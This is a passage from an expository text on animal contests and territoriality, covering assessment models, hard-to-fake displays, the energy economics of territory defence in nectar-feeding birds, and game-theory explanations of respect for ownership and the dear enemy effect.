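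Briffa and Elwood (2009), in *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests*, pointed out that this works only if rivals don't hurt each other. If they do, a stronger winner brings the loser to its limit sooner, which shortens the contest even if the loser learns nothing about its rival. The cumulative assessment model describes this case.

| How the loser decides | Effect of a stronger loser on length | Effect of a stronger winner on length |
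|---|---|---|
| Own limit, costs only from its own actions | Longer | None, or slightly longer |
| Own limit, costs also from the rival's blows | Longer | Shorter |
| Comparison with the rival | Longer | Shorter |

To tell the last two apart, Briffa and Elwood recommended looking at how a fight develops. Animals that are approaching a limit may return to milder behaviour, while animals that compare themselves step by step should not. Fallow deer clash less often as a fight goes on, which does not fit mutual assessment. When hermit crabs fight over shells, the attacker raps its own shell against the defender's in bouts that can become stronger or weaker. Briffa and Elwood thought the cumulative model described these fights reasonably well.

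Studies that reported results separately for winners and losers made it possible to compare species. In *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025) expected animals with dangerous weapons to use mutual assessment, because an armed animal that repeatedly fought to its limit would soon be badly harmed. Their meta-analysis combined earlier studies of 36 species, with 80 correlations between contest length and a trait linked to winning, 40 for losers and 40 for winners. They classed contests as costly in the 22 species whose rivals used weapons on each other. The other 14 species fought without weapons or did not touch each other.

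The result was the opposite of what they had expected. In the armed species, contests were longer when the loser was stronger, and on average the winner's strength made no difference, as self-assessment predicts. The unarmed species had no common pattern. Five appeared to use self-assessment, five appeared to use mutual assessment, and four fitted neither. Massote and colleagues suggest that weapons evolve where a loser has little other chance to breed. Such an animal would have reason to fight to its limit against any rival, as male fig wasps often do.

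That explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it, since few studies have measured how many offspring winners and losers go on to have. Having weapons is also only a rough guide to how dangerous fighting is for a species. Individual results varied widely, and an average near zero for winners could combine species in which stronger winners shorten contests with species in which they lengthen them. Some animals also switch rules during a contest, comparing themselves with their opponent while they display and then fighting to their own limit once they make contact. Still, the average result for armed species is hard to reconcile with the idea that animals in dangerous fights usually judge their opponents and leave in time.

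In *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests*, Rayner, Green and colleagues (2025) studied contests between packs of banded mongooses in Uganda. The packs fight over food, territory and fertile females, and these fights cause at least a tenth of adult deaths of known cause. Observers recorded 633 encounters over 21 years, and Rayner and colleagues analysed the 253 that they could classify with reasonable confidence as either noisy threats and chases or physical fights. They measured a pack's strength mainly by its number of adult males. The odds that an encounter became a fight rose by about two thirds for each standard deviation increase in the number of males in the losing pack. The number in the winning pack also had a positive effect, but this could have been due to chance.

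Mutual assessment would predict a clear negative effect for the winners, but the data rule out anything more than a slight one. However, Rayner and colleagues had no record of how long the encounters lasted, and they usually could not tell whether both packs had chosen to fight or one had attacked the other. They suggest that a pack can take its time judging its own numbers, but counting a rival pack during a confrontation is difficult and dangerous.

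Experience may not do much to help animals judge a rival either. Camerlink, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies*, suspected that animals have to learn this skill. They put 316 pigs through two contests each and gave some of them intense fighting experience in between. Many pairs settled the contest without fighting, especially unequal pairs in the second contest. But even among the experienced pigs, the costs of a contest rose with the loser's strength and did not depend on the winner's.

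Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap offer a reason why natural selection might not favour mutual assessment even in animals capable of it. In their version of the Hawk–Dove game, weak and strong animals decide how much effort to spend on assessing an opponent. A total effort of *E* multiplies the chance of a mistake by e^(−*aE*), where *a* measures how informative the effort is. But effort reduces fitness, and some ways of testing an opponent, such as a tug of war, give the opponent just as much information. A weak animal that tests its rival this way reveals its own weakness, and may do better to rely on what it knows about the population as a whole.

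Haluts, Jordan and Gov (2023) conclude in *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics* that experiments rarely provide more than anecdotal evidence for one class of contest model over another. They think this is partly because researchers can seldom measure RHP directly, and partly because the models mostly predict how a contest ends and ignore how the animals move during it.

### Displays that are hard to fake

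Displays offer a cleaner test, because an animal that only hears or sees its rival suffers no injuries that could push it to its limit. Ethologists call a display ritualized when it has evolved into a standard, often exaggerated signal. The roaring of red deer is one of the best-known examples. During the autumn rut, a successful stag guards a group of hinds, and other stags try to take them from him.

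Tim Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon studied these stags on the Scottish island of Rum and published the classic account of their roaring in 1979. A challenger and the holder of a harem usually begin by roaring at each other, often for several minutes. If neither leaves, they may walk up and down side by side, and then lock antlers. Many challengers leave before a fight starts. Roaring is exhausting and uses some of the same muscles as fighting, so a stag in poor condition can't keep up a high rate. Clutton-Brock and Albon found that the stags that roared fastest also tended to be the better fighters. When they played recorded roars to harem holders, the holders roared back, and did so faster when the recorded roars were faster.

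Roars also carry information about size, because a larger stag has a longer vocal tract, which lowers the resonant frequencies of its voice. In 2005 David Reby and colleagues altered these frequencies in recordings so that the same caller sounded larger or smaller. Harem holders roared more in reply to the larger-sounding callers and lowered their own voices further by pulling the larynx down towards the breastbone. This makes a stag sound bigger than it is, but all adult stags do it and the larynx can go no lower than the breastbone, so the deepest roars still come from large animals. These playbacks are good evidence that stags attend to a rival's ability, but weaker evidence that roaring makes a weaker stag leave, because all the stags that heard them were defending harems.

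Benítez, Pappano and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for mutual assessment in a wild primate*, played recorded calls to geladas, large monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands. A "leader" male lives with a harem, which bachelor males try to take over. High-status males in their prime give more calls in a bout, at a lower pitch and over a wider vocal range. Each of 60 animals (20 bachelors, 20 leaders and 20 females) heard one high-quality and one low-quality bout. Bachelors were more likely to approach the loudspeaker when it played the low-quality bout, from a male whose harem might be easy to take. Leaders looked longer towards the high-quality calls, and females did not distinguish between the two.

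The difference between bachelors and leaders may reflect their roles more than any comparison of strength. Benítez and colleagues ran a stricter test on 11 leaders whose own calls they had recorded. Leaders with better calls responded more strongly to the high-quality playback, as expected if males compare themselves with the caller, but the sample is small. In natural displays, males were also more likely to join in with a male whose calls were similar in quality to their own.

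The most direct manipulation of RHP was done on funnel-web spiders. Two spiders disputing a web shake it early in the contest, which reveals any difference in their mass, and the lighter one leaves. Maynard Smith reports that gluing a small lead weight to the back of the likely loser can turn it into the winner. The weight doesn't make the spider stronger, so the natural interpretation is that its opponent felt a heavier rival through the web and left. That would be mutual assessment, but the weighted spider may also have felt heavier itself and held out for longer. Maynard Smith's brief account gives no figures that would distinguish these explanations.

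Evolution can equip an animal with a mane or a crest that makes it look bigger. In Maynard Smith and Parker's model, a mutant that looks one size larger but behaves according to its real size always invades the population if opponents can't detect the bluff. It scares off opponents of its own size and never ends up in a serious fight, because whenever it is willing to attack, its opponent is willing to retreat.

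Selection on the opponents prevents this, because they do better if they can recognise real size. Detecting bluff helps when two animals look equal but are not, but it does harm when they look unequal but are really equal, because animals that cannot detect bluff would settle that contest without a fight. If the two situations are equally common, the ability to detect bluff spreads only if C is less than twice V. Extensive bluff is therefore most likely to survive in species whose fights are dangerous, even if the animals could learn to detect it.

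Hurd (1997), in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, distinguishes signals that some animals are unable to give, such as a fast roar, from signals that any animal could give. Any bird could grow a patch of dark feathers like that of a dominant Harris sparrow, so it is less obvious why weak birds don't all do so. In Hurd's model, animals attack rivals that signal equal strength, flee from those that signal more, and give those that signal less a chance to leave. A weak bluffer takes the prize from other weak animals without a fight, but strong ones attack it as an equal. A weak animal does no better by bluffing if the harm from fighting a stronger animal exceeds the harm from fighting an equal by at least V/2, where V is the value of the prize. The signal can then be reliable even if producing it has no disadvantage in itself, because strong rivals attack those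 that exaggerate.

According to the "handicap principle" of the biologist Amotz Zahavi, burdensome signals are reliable because only strong animals can bear them. In Hurd's model, however, strong animals are the first to abandon a signal as it becomes more burdensome, since they could win by fighting and so gain less from avoiding fights. When the burden is great enough, the stable outcome is for weak animals to use the burdensome signal and strong ones to use the signal that carries no burden. Burdensome signals can indicate strength only if they are easier for strong animals to produce, as a fast roar presumably is for a fit stag.

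Some animals bluff. The mantis shrimp *Gonodactylus bredini* lives in cavities in coral rubble, and a resident often threatens intruders by spreading a pair of claw-like limbs. Eldridge Adams and Roy Caldwell found that residents threatened more often just after moulting, when they were too soft to fight, and that these threats often drove off much stronger intruders. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons explained this with a model in which threatening harms a resident only if a stronger intruder attacks, because it leaves the resident exposed to worse injury. An intruder can't see whether a resident has moulted. At the ESS, the strongest and the weakest residents threaten, and those in between do not. Strong residents rarely meet an intruder that could hurt them. Residents of middling strength can defeat some of the intruders that a threat would deter, so they gain less from threatening, and it leaves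 them exposed to stronger intruders. The weakest have the most to lose if an intruder attacks, but they have no other way of keeping their cavity.

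## When a territory is worth defending

An animal that holds a territory, an area it tries to keep rivals out of, faces repeated contests. Each intruder may be easy to drive off, but the owner benefits only if the territory provides more over a whole day than the chasing and displaying use up.

Jerram Brown (1964), in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*, proposed that territorial behaviour depends on two conditions. Something the animals need must be in short supply, and it must be economically defendable, meaning that an individual gains more than it loses by keeping others away. The gain may be food, a mate or a place to nest. The losses are time, energy, missed opportunities and the risk of injury. *Good guardian, bad parent*, a 2025 study of how Darwin's finches trade defence against parental care, adds that a bird calling at its boundary is also easier for predators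 to find.

Brandt's cormorants show why the second condition matters. They feed at sea, where no bird could keep others away from the fish, so they defend only the nest and a few feet of bare ground around it, even when fish are scarce. A male sage grouse could physically guard a patch of food for his young, but Brown called this food "physically but not economically defendable". It is plentiful in the breeding season, and a male displaying near the nest would attract predators. Males instead fight over small display sites on a communal ground, where a few dominant males obtained 74% of 174 observed matings.

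Some of Brown's contemporaries thought territories had evolved to keep populations in check. That explanation has the same weakness as the idea that animals fight with restraint for the good of the species. Brown instead considered what an individual gains and loses by defending a territory.

### The sunbird's energy budget

Frank Gill and Larry Wolf tested the idea on golden-winged sunbirds in Kenya, which weigh about 15 g and feed on nectar. Outside the breeding season, some males defend patches of a tall mint whose flowers slowly refill after each visit. *Comparative Foraging Efficiencies of Some Montane Sunbirds in Kenya* (Gill and Wolf, 1978) reports that a male spends about 1.2 seconds on each flower and removes about 90% of the nectar, whether the flower is nearly full or nearly empty. If the flowers hold twice as much, he needs to visit only about half as many. Keeping other birds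 away lets nectar build up, so he spends less time feeding.

In a 1975 paper they calculated whether defending a territory is worth the energy. A sunbird uses about 400 calories an hour perching, 1,000 feeding and 3,000 chasing intruders. (These are small calories, a thousandth of those on food labels.) It needs about 8 hours to collect a day's energy if each flower holds 1 microlitre of nectar, 4 hours at 2 microlitres and 2.7 hours at 3.

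Suppose that defence raises the average nectar per flower from 2 microlitres to 3. The bird then feeds for 1.3 fewer hours a day and perches instead, which saves 600 calories an hour, or 780 in total. Males spent about 0.28 hours a day on defence, which used 2,600 calories an hour more than perching, or 728 in total. The owner's net gain is 52 calories a day, which another 72 seconds of defence would cancel.

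Defence is worthwhile only if it saves at least 1.2 hours of feeding. If feeding time keeps falling in proportion to the nectar in each flower, the break-even levels are as follows.

| Nectar in undefended flowers (microlitres) | Hours of feeding needed there | Nectar a territory must offer to repay defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 10.2 |
| 7 | 1.1 | No amount is enough |

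The required improvement grows quickly because a bird at good flowers has little feeding time left to save. Birds Outside My Window's *The Cheapest Way To Go* (2013) summarizes the 1975 result as a comparison between two places, in which defending really good flowers takes less energy than feeding freely at poor ones.

Gill and Wolf (1979), in *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors*, measured how much nectar rivals take by marking flower heads and recording every visitor for four hours each morning. Territorial males lost 8% of the available nectar to other birds, while males without territories lost at least 36%. Gill and Wolf calculated that these losses raised the share of the day a male had to spend feeding from 15% to 25% without a territory and from 18% to 21% with one. Most of the territorial data came from 1973, a dry year with few flowers, and most of the other data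 from 1975, a wetter year, so some of the difference may be due to the season.

In 1975, males got 2.7 microlitres of nectar per visit from undefended flowers. Gill and Wolf calculated that, for defence to break even, a territory would have to provide 4.0 microlitres per visit if defence took 2% of the day, and 5.5 if it took 3%. Without competitors, the flowers would have provided 4.4. Gill and Wolf concluded that defence was not worthwhile, and the birds generally did not defend. The margin was narrow, though, because a territory that lost 8% of its nectar, as those of 1973 did, would have provided about 4.0, enough to break even if defence took 2% of the day. On some days undefended flowers gave only 1 to 1.5 microlitres, and a few males then became territorial.

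### Too little food and too much

An owner has to be able to live on its territory, so the poorest flowers in the table are not the best ones to defend, even though a small improvement is enough to make defending them worthwhile. If defended flowers held only 0.7 microlitres, a sunbird would have to feed for more than 11 hours a day, which would leave almost no time for chasing intruders. Territorial males had their lowest intakes, below 2 microlitres per flower, just before they abandoned their territories.

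In a 1976 paper in *Science*, Lynn Carpenter and Richard MacMillen set out the lower and upper limits on how productive a patch can be for a bird to benefit from defending it. Let E be the energy a bird needs each day without defending anything, T the extra energy needed for defence, and P the energy the patch produces daily. A bird gets a fraction *a* of P if it shares the patch and a larger fraction *b* if it defends it.

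- If *b*P is less than E + T, the territory cannot support its owner. The lower threshold is therefore P = (E + T)/*b*.
- If *a*P is at least E, the bird gets all it needs without defending. The upper threshold is therefore P = E/*a*.

Suppose that *a* is 0.64 and *b* is 0.92, to match the sunbirds' losses, and that defence adds 10% to the day's needs. The patch is then worth defending only if it produces between about 1.2 and 1.6 times what one bird needs. If defence added more than 44%, the lower threshold would be above the upper one, and the patch would not be worth defending at any level of food.

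Carpenter and MacMillen tested this on the 'i'iwi, a Hawaiian honeycreeper that drinks nectar. As predicted, the birds defended patches of intermediate productivity but not those where nectar was very scarce or very plentiful.

A field study can't easily separate the amount of food from everything else that changes with it. Powers and McKee (1994), in *The Effect of Food Availability on Time and Energy Expenditures*, controlled the food directly at four feeders that male blue-throated hummingbirds defended in the mountains of Arizona. The most common intruders of another species were black-chinned hummingbirds, which weigh less than half as much. When the feeders never ran out, owners chased only 11% of these small intruders. When each feeder held only enough sugar solution for about 1.4 blue-throated hummingbirds a day, owners chased 48%. That fits an upper threshold, although food was restricted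 at all the feeders in the first half of the study and unlimited in the second, so the time of the season could also have contributed.

A more recent example comes from Steller's jays that eat people's food at campgrounds. In *Failed despots and the equitable distribution of fitness in a subsidized species*, Brunk (2022) found that dominant jays did not keep subordinates away from this food. Jays of all ranks ate similar amounts of it and had similar numbers of young, although Brunk had expected dominant birds to hold the best places and reproduce more.

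Other studies have found more aggression where food is richer, which is what the model predicts just above the lower threshold. *Cavity nesting birds show behavioural plasticity to simulated territorial intrusions* (2025) found weak to moderate evidence that chickadees and nuthatches responded more aggressively to intruders when a bark beetle outbreak gave them more to eat. *Terrestrial invasive species alter marine vertebrate behaviour* (2023) compared damselfish, which defend patches of algae, near islands with seabirds, whose nutrients enrich the algae, and near islands that rats had invaded. The fish near the seabird islands were probably more aggressive, but the range of plausible estimates included no difference. Neither result contradicts an upper threshold, since food may never have been plentiful enough to reach it. They do show that it is a mistake to summarise the theory as predicting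 less fighting whenever there is more food. To test the theory properly, researchers have to estimate both thresholds before looking at the behaviour.

### Intruders and clumped food

Rich food also attracts more intruders, which raises both thresholds. Together they take more from a bird that does not defend, so *a* falls and the upper threshold rises. Owners also have more defending to do, so T grows and the lower threshold rises. In the example above, suppose that birds without territories lose 46% of the nectar, the upper estimate for the sunbirds, and that defence adds 20% to the day's needs. The range in which defence is worthwhile then moves up to between 1.3 and 1.9 times one bird's needs, so a patch that was only just worth defending before no longer is.

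Owners can also change how large an area they defend. Eberhard and Ewald (1994), in *Food availability, intrusion pressure and territory size*, gave male Anna's hummingbirds patches of 20 artificial flowers with a controlled nectar supply, and measured how far from the centre each owner chased intruders. When food was plentiful, owners with more intruders defended a smaller area (the correlation was −0.69 across 22 territories), and those with the most intruders defended little more than the flowers. An owner that chases one bird a long way leaves the flowers open to the next.

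After Eberhard and Ewald reduced the food in half of the patches, neither food nor intruders clearly predicted territory size. They suspected that two effects were cancelling out. Rich food draws intruders, which makes a large territory harder to hold. But if intruders are few, the owner of a rich patch gains more by stopping them at a distance because it has more to protect.

Whether a territory is worth defending depends on how the food is spread. One bird can watch 20 flowers in a clump from a single perch, but if they were scattered over a meadow, guarding them would keep it flying all day and might still fail. Studies of how foraging animals interfere with one another often ignore the layout of the food. Vahl, van der Meer and colleagues argue that this may be a serious mistake, since experiments on defence suggest that layout is essential.

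Rufous hummingbirds adjust the size of their territories to the density of flowers. They stop in mountain meadows on their way south to Mexico, arriving at a weight of about 3.3 g and gaining 1.2 to 2.3 g in about a week. Kodric-Brown and Brown (1978), in *Influence of Economics, Interspecific Competition, and Sexual Dimorphism on Territoriality*, found that the birds' territories in Arizona varied 100-fold in area but only 5-fold in the number of flowers. A bird in a sparse meadow evidently defends more ground to get a similar amount of nectar.

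Carpenter, David Paton and Mark Hixon showed that this was a response to the food itself. When they covered half of the flowers in a territory with cloth, the owner enlarged it, according to Stanford University's *Optimally Foraging Hummers* (1988). They also replaced the owner's usual perch with one mounted on a sensitive scale, which weighed the bird each time it landed. The birds adjusted the size of their territories by trial and error until they gained as much weight per day as they could. A bird fattening up for a long flight can still use food beyond the day's needs, so the upper threshold should be higher than E/*a*.

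An animal can defend a territory and still share it. In winter, pied wagtails defend stretches of river bank where insects wash up. An owner, usually an adult male, sometimes lets a second bird stay, often a female or a young one. The Rattling Crow (2024), a natural history blog, recounts Nick Davies and Alasdair Houston's study of these "satellites". Satellites eat some of the owner's insects but also help to chase intruders away, and owners were more likely to accept them when food was abundant.

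A made-up example shows how tolerating a satellite can benefit a territory owner. Suppose that on a day of plentiful food and many intruders, a lone owner spends 20% of its time chasing. A satellite halves that time but lowers the owner's feeding rate by 10%. The owner then feeds for 90% of the day at 90% of the full rate, so its intake is 81% of the maximum, compared with 80% if it were alone. On a poor day with few intruders, a lone owner might spend only 5% of its time chasing. The same satellite would then reduce the owner's intake from 95% to 88% of the maximum, so the owner should drive it away.

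### Is energy a good measure of fitness?

The models use calories as the measure of success, but natural selection depends on reproduction. Gill and Wolf wrote that they did not yet know how much nectar loss affects a sunbird's survival or breeding. They assumed that a bird that needs less time to feed has more time to avoid predators, build up reserves and reproduce. This assumption is reasonable for a small bird outside the breeding season, when it mainly has to stay alive, and the theory has worked best on such birds.

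Food did not explain why male calliope hummingbirds defended territories in the breeding season. Armstrong (1987), in *Economics of Breeding Territoriality in Male Calliope Hummingbirds*, sampled nectar on territories in a British Columbia meadow and on undefended ground nearby. Throughout the two-month season, the males could have collected energy faster on the undefended ground. By June their territories had no profitable flowers left, and the males fed almost entirely elsewhere but kept defending the territories. In May, when the territories still had a fair amount of nectar, Armstrong covered every profitable flower on them. The owners stayed and kept the same boundaries.

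Females nested in the trees along the edge of the meadow and visited the males on their territories. Armstrong suggested that the males had chosen sites with prominent perches near the nests, and that access to females outweighed the lost nectar. He did not count matings, so this explanation is less certain than the finding that the energy model failed.

Powers and McKee's experiment supports the same conclusion. When food was unlimited, the blue-throated hummingbirds tolerated most of the small intruders. But they chased about 80% of intruding males and females of their own species whether food was unlimited or scarce. When it was scarce, the owners took only 64 kilojoules a day from the feeders, less than the 82 such a bird uses. Powers and McKee suggested that these territories also had a role in mating.

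Neither result shows that defending a territory left the birds worse off overall. If a territory brings matings, a male may gain offspring while losing energy, and Brown's definition still applies because it includes mates. But counting such benefits makes the idea harder to refute, because a researcher can explain almost any territory that seems not worth defending by pointing afterwards to a benefit that nobody measured. The energy models are more useful as tests because measurements can show that they are wrong.

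## Respect for owners and tolerance of neighbours

Defending a territory takes little effort if intruders leave as soon as the owner appears, and in many species they usually do. *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) lists examples from sea urchins to mammals. It isn't obvious why intruders should give way, since they may be as strong as the owner and need the site just as much.

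Ownership may settle contests by convention, as arrival order can. Maynard Smith and Parker added the roles of owner and intruder to the Hawk–Dove game. Biologists call the strategy of playing Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder "Bourgeois".

Suppose owners and intruders are equally strong, the site is worth V to both, and each animal is the owner in half of its contests. In a Bourgeois population, an intruder that attacks is in the same position as a latecomer that attacks, so it loses on average if V is less than C. An owner gets V by attacking and only V/2 by displaying. Bourgeois is therefore an ESS whenever V is less than C. The four pure strategies have the following payoffs in such a population, averaged over both roles.

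| Strategy | Average payoff | With V = 2 and C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | V/2 | 1 |
| Always Dove | V/4 | 0.5 |
| Always Hawk | (3V − C)/4 | −1 |
| Dove if owner, Hawk if intruder | (2V − C)/4 | −1.5 |

The reverse rule, "play Dove if owner, Hawk if intruder", is stable under the same condition, because swapping the two labels does not change the calculation. Every site would go to the latest arrival, who would then give it up to the next one.

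Like the rule that larger animals yield to smaller ones, this solution is paradoxical, and animals almost never follow it. Kokko and colleagues knew of only two reported cases, a social spider and captive goldeye fish, and other researchers have questioned the spider case. Maynard Smith suggested that animals following this solution would move around so much that they would have no time to breed, but he did not work out the consequences. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018) describes earlier work in which small differences in fighting ability or in the value of the site are enough to tip animals that learn from experience towards Bourgeois.

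### The speckled wood butterfly

For years the best evidence for Bourgeois came from the speckled wood butterfly, which Nick Davies studied near Oxford in the hot summer of 1976 and later described in an interview (Sridhar 2018, *Revisiting Davies 1978*). Males perch in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and wait for females, while other males patrol the canopy. When a canopy male flew down into an occupied patch, the two spiralled around each other for a few seconds, and the intruder left.

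Davies caught owners in a net and waited until another male had settled in the patch. When he released the original owner, the newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for only a minute or two. Owners he released into an empty patch quickly took it over again, so capture did not seem to have disabled them. In five cases he slipped a second male into an occupied patch without the owner noticing. When those two males met, they fought far harder than usual, as Bourgeois predicts if both are following the rule for owners.

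Later work did not support this. In *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, Wickman and Wiklund (1983) filmed fights that averaged 50 and 85 seconds in the first two days, much longer than the flights Davies saw. Leimar and McNamara report that in field observations, an owner that had left its patch for a while typically won it back from the newcomer. Some researchers suggested that Davies's original owners lost because they had cooled down in the net while the newcomers basked.

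Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, tested both ideas on two populations of the butterfly. They ruled out body temperature and concluded that residency is not an arbitrary cue in this species. They think more aggressive males tend to become residents, and that each win makes them more likely to win again. Leimar and McNamara report that males in a large outdoor cage persisted longer in a contest if they had recently met females near the territory.

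Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior*, doubts that these flights are contests in the usual sense. Butterflies have no weapons, and there is no good evidence that a male can harm a rival or reliably tell the sex of a butterfly in flight. Each male may be chasing the other in case it is a female, and give up when that seems too unlikely. This explanation fits many of the observed flight durations, but only because it lets a male's persistence depend on his abilities and experience, as the contest models do. Studies of duration alone will therefore not show which explanation is right.

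Davies now thinks he accepted the arbitrary convention as an explanation too quickly. He still believes the intruders he studied left because a patch was not worth a long fight. Most of the canopy males eventually got a patch, which he compared to getting a seat on a bus.

### Owners with more to lose

Krebs, in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, removed pairs of great tits from their territories, let others move in, and then released the original owners. The fights were longer and more physical than ordinary contests with neighbours or intruders, and the replacements were more likely to win the longer they had held the site, as we would expect if animals fight harder for a place because they know it or have put work into it. If ownership were only a convention, a few minutes of occupation should count as much as a week.

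*Territoriality among male red-winged blackbirds* reports a similar result. Males spent 7 days in captivity while replacements held their territories for 2 to 7 days. The original owners took their territories back from replacements that had been there for only a few days, but not from those that had been there for 6 or 7. Every original owner was away for the same time, so differences in the effects of captivity can't explain this. Both experiments show that a site becomes more valuable to its holder over time, which gives ordinary owners a reason to fight harder than intruders.

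### Animals with nothing to lose

Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, raised a different objection that applies even if owners are stronger. The basic game treats V and C as fixed, but both depend on how other animals in the population behave. If others respect ownership, the winner of a territory will probably keep it for a long time, so V is high. C is also low, because an animal that retreats from every owner may never breed and so, like a male fig wasp, has little to lose by fighting.

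Suppose that an owner can expect to raise four young, that only one intruder in twenty ever finds a vacant territory, and that the loser of a fight always dies. An intruder that respects owners can expect 0.2 young. If it attacks, it can expect four times its chance of winning, so it should attack whenever that chance is above 5%. V is then 3.8 and C is 0.2, and because V is greater than C, Bourgeois is not stable. Grafen called this the desperado effect. It occurs only when territories last for some time, breeding requires a territory, and vacancies are rare.

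Speckled woods probably meet none of the three conditions. A patch of sunlight disappears within hours, new ones keep forming, and some mating probably happens elsewhere. *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly* (Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues, 2007) reports that residents mated about twice as often as other males in an enclosure with one patch. A patch is therefore worth having, but a male without one still has mating prospects that he could lose by fighting. In the example above, if nine intruders in ten could expect to find a vacancy, attacking would be worthwhile only with a more than 90% chance of winning.

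The objection also applies to the rule "yield if smaller". If only winners breed and adults do not grow, the smallest animals will always lose, so they have no reason to yield. Grafen called such differences divisive. Age is not divisive if older animals win, because a young animal that yields can expect its turn later, as some subordinates in stable groups do. A rule that favoured the young would fail, since old animals would have no later turn to wait for.

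Grafen concluded that owners of long-term territories win because they are better fighters, and that observers overestimate how often intruders defer to them. An animal looking for a vacant territory has to approach each one to find out whether it is occupied. It may also test several owners before it attacks the weakest one. Each of these visits looks like a win for the owner, and the observer may miss the one real fight.

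### When the number of rivals can change

Kokko and colleagues agreed that V and C depend on the population's behaviour, but pointed out that the number of competitors does too. If floaters (animals without a territory) often attack owners, many floaters die, and the survivors find vacancies sooner. Waiting for a vacancy may then be better than attacking an owner out of desperation.

In their model, each owner produces one young per unit of time, and all young start as floaters. Owners and floaters die from causes other than fighting at rates *m* and *f*. Each floater visits *v* occupied territories per unit of time. The owner is willing to fight with probability *x* and the floater with probability *y*. If both are willing, they fight, each wins half the time, and the loser dies with probability *d*. The number of floaters per territory then settles at

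*n* = (1 − *m*)/(*f* + *vdxy*)

so *n* falls as fights become more frequent or more dangerous. Let *m* and *f* be 0.5 and *v* be 10, as in one of their examples, and let owners always defend. The model's rates then imply the following chances that a floater gets a territory before it dies.

| Chance that a loser dies | Other floaters challenge owners | Floaters per territory | Chance for a floater that never challenges | Chance for a floater that always challenges |
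|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never | 1.0 | 50% | 65% |
| 50% | Always | 0.09 | 94% | 81% |
| 10% | Never | 1.0 | 50% | 85% |
| 10% | Always | 0.33 | 80% | 88% |

The first row shows the desperado effect, in which a floater gains by attacking owners that everyone else respects. In the second row, so many floaters have died fighting that waiting is better. When fights are this dangerous, the stable outcome is for owners always to defend and floaters to challenge them only some of the time, which Kokko and colleagues call partial respect. When only 10% of losers die, challenging is better whatever other floaters do, so nobody respects ownership.

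Owners face no such trade-off. The more readily they defend, the fewer floaters survive to challenge them and the safer a territory becomes, so defending it remains the best choice. In the model, owners and intruders therefore behave differently even though owners are not assumed to be stronger.

It does not rule out the reverse rule, which is an ESS whenever full or partial respect is. But that rule is hard to reach from a population in which everyone fights over everything, which Kokko and colleagues considered the most likely ancestral state. They started there with 1,000 random sets of values for *m*, *f*, *d* and *v*. Full or partial respect evolved in 592 cases, and 398 stayed with no respect. The reverse rule evolved in only 10, and in those, owners died from causes other than fighting at an average of 44 times the rate of floaters. Random values are not a sample of real species, so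 these proportions don't show how common each outcome should be in nature. They do offer a good reason why the reverse rule is so rare.

Differences in strength can reinforce respect for ownership, but they aren't necessary for it. In another example, Kokko and colleagues modelled a population in which half the animals were strong and always beat weak ones. Strong animals made up 94% of owners and 48% of floaters. Floaters challenged owners in about 23% of encounters, compared with about 40% when all animals were equally strong.

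On this view, Kemp and Wiklund's butterflies may not respect ownership. The contests began immediately, so intruders were not reluctant to fight, and residents may have won only because they were better fighters. To distinguish respect from fighting ability, researchers need to record how often intruders decline to fight, as well as who wins. Kokko and colleagues cite a study of cichlid fish that left out the 95% of encounters in which the intruder retreated without a fight.

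Intruders may also become more cautious because some owners defend more readily than others. Hinsch and Komdeur (2017), in *Punish the thief*, modelled this variation with intruders that can learn about it. In the model, selection favours intruders that avoid aggressive owners, which in turn favours aggression in owners. Ownership can persist even if defence does little to stop a theft already under way, because defence discourages future thefts.

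### Dear enemies

Two neighbours who share a boundary are both owners, and they may meet every day for months. Many territorial animals react less aggressively to a neighbour than to a stranger. Biologists call this the dear enemy effect.

Researchers often test tolerance of neighbours with recorded calls, because a loudspeaker can play a neighbour's or a stranger's call from the same place at the same volume. In the song sparrow experiments in *Enemies are not always dear*, a trial began when the territory owner and his neighbour were both silent and the owner was more than 15 m from the loudspeaker. An observer 20 m from the loudspeaker described the owner's behaviour into a microphone during 3 minutes of song and 5 minutes of silence. Twenty minutes after the first trial ended, the owner heard the other type of song, neighbour or stranger. Alternating which came first helps ensure that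 fatigue or irritation from the first trial is not mistaken for a reaction to the second singer.

The effect has two main explanations. One is that neighbours are familiar with each other. *Dear Enemies Elicit Lower Androgen Responses to Territorial Challenges than Unfamiliar Intruders* distinguishes two versions of this explanation. Neighbours that have already met may be less likely to misjudge which of them would win, or they may not need to fight because they already know each other's strength. The other explanation is that neighbours are less of a threat. A neighbour already has a territory, so it may want only to mate with the owner's partner, while a stranger may want the whole territory.

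The two explanations lead to different predictions when a familiar neighbour becomes more or less of a threat. Male song sparrows treated neighbours more mildly than strangers except while their mates were fertile, when a neighbour might father some of the young. *Extra-Pair Mating and Evolution of Cooperative Neighbourhoods* describes a similar change in skylarks. Males were milder towards neighbours in the middle of the breeding season, but became more aggressive again once the fledglings were independent. Familiarity cannot explain either change, since the birds presumably knew their neighbours at least as well when they became less tolerant. Familiarity is an even worse explanation for the behaviour of European rabbits, which reacted more and more strongly when experimenters repeatedly put a neighbour's droppings in their territories.

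These cases favour the threat explanation, but familiarity may still matter. An owner needs to recognise its neighbours before it can treat them differently, and it may learn from earlier encounters how dangerous they are.

### Nasty neighbours

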